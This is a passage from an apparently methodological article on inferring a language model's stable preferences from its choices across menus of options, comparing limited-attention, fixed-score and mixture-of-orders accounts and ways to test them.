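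In the same experiment, participants also ranked the options after choosing, and Cattaneo and colleagues did not use these rankings in their estimates. In the sample that had faced every menu, the recovered shares of people preferring one option to another differed from the reported shares by 3.8 points on average. A study of a language model could make a similar comparison by asking the model to rank all five suppliers in a fresh conversation. Its ranking may be unreliable, but it would at least come from a different source than the menu choices.

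### Predicting menus that the fit has not seen

A flexible account can fit the 31 menus just by having enough free parameters. Fixed scores and independent attention have five each, the set-weight rule has 31, and a mixture can draw on all 720 orders of five options and a default. A fairer test fits each account to some of the menus and scores its predictions for the rest by the average log probability it assigned to the answers. Every menu should be held out at some point. Aguiar and colleagues warn that a limited-attention model may describe an incomplete set of menus well and then fail once the missing menus are added.

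In the three-supplier example, suppose the choices follow independent attention and the experimenter holds out {a, c}. Independent attention correctly predicts 30% for a. Fixed scores taken from the full menu predict 68%. The set-weight rule gives only a range of 18% to 56%, because the other menus don't determine the weight of the set {a, c}. A mixture of orders predicts exactly 30%, as independent attention does, because a has that share alone and on the full menu, and under any mixture its share on {a, c} must lie between the two. Good predictions could therefore rule out fixed scores, but only the direct evidence could separate inattention from a mixture of orders.

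The main results and the accounts they would favour are:

| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Removing b leaves a's share unchanged within the margin, removing a raises b's, and the factors agree across menus | Independent attention, or a mixture of orders that mimics it |
| Removing either option raises the other's share, but adding an option changes the odds against the default for only one of the two | The set-weight rule |
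| The odds between all outcomes are the same on every menu | Fixed scores with decoding noise |
| Adding an option raises another's share by more than the margin | Limited attention with linked options, or scores that depend on the menu, over any fixed mixture of orders |
| In forced choices with balanced orders, a cycle's weakest win rate is clearly above 57% | Several orders over one order with independent attention |
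| The model switches when told about a better option it had not mentioned, but not when told about a worse one | Limited attention over mood and decoding noise |
| The default's share rises as the menu grows | None of the attention rules; the model may find long menus hard or may be declining to choose |
| The recovered order reverses when the list does | A position effect, not a preference |

Even if the result favours one account, the model may not have a stable preference. The recovered order is stable if it is the same across wordings, temperatures and default positions. For default positions, the order must be the same whether "none of these" is first or last in the list, and the five ticked forms together must give the same order as the menus without a tick. Attention can change between these conditions without counting against stability, since a new wording could well draw more notice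 to *a*.

Because of sampling error, the estimated orders will rarely all match, so the definition needs a practical version. The experimenter computes a confidence set of orders for each condition. The five ticked forms count as one condition, because each form alone shows only which suppliers replace the ticked one. The claim that a ranks above b is stable if every condition's confidence set excludes the orders with b above a. If one set excludes them and another includes orders of both kinds, the experimenter needs more answers for the second condition. If two conditions rank a and b in opposite orders, the preference depends on the prompt or the settings, and more answers will not change that. At temperatures other than 1, the experimenter should use the odds test, because the removal test can fail there even when the order has not changed.
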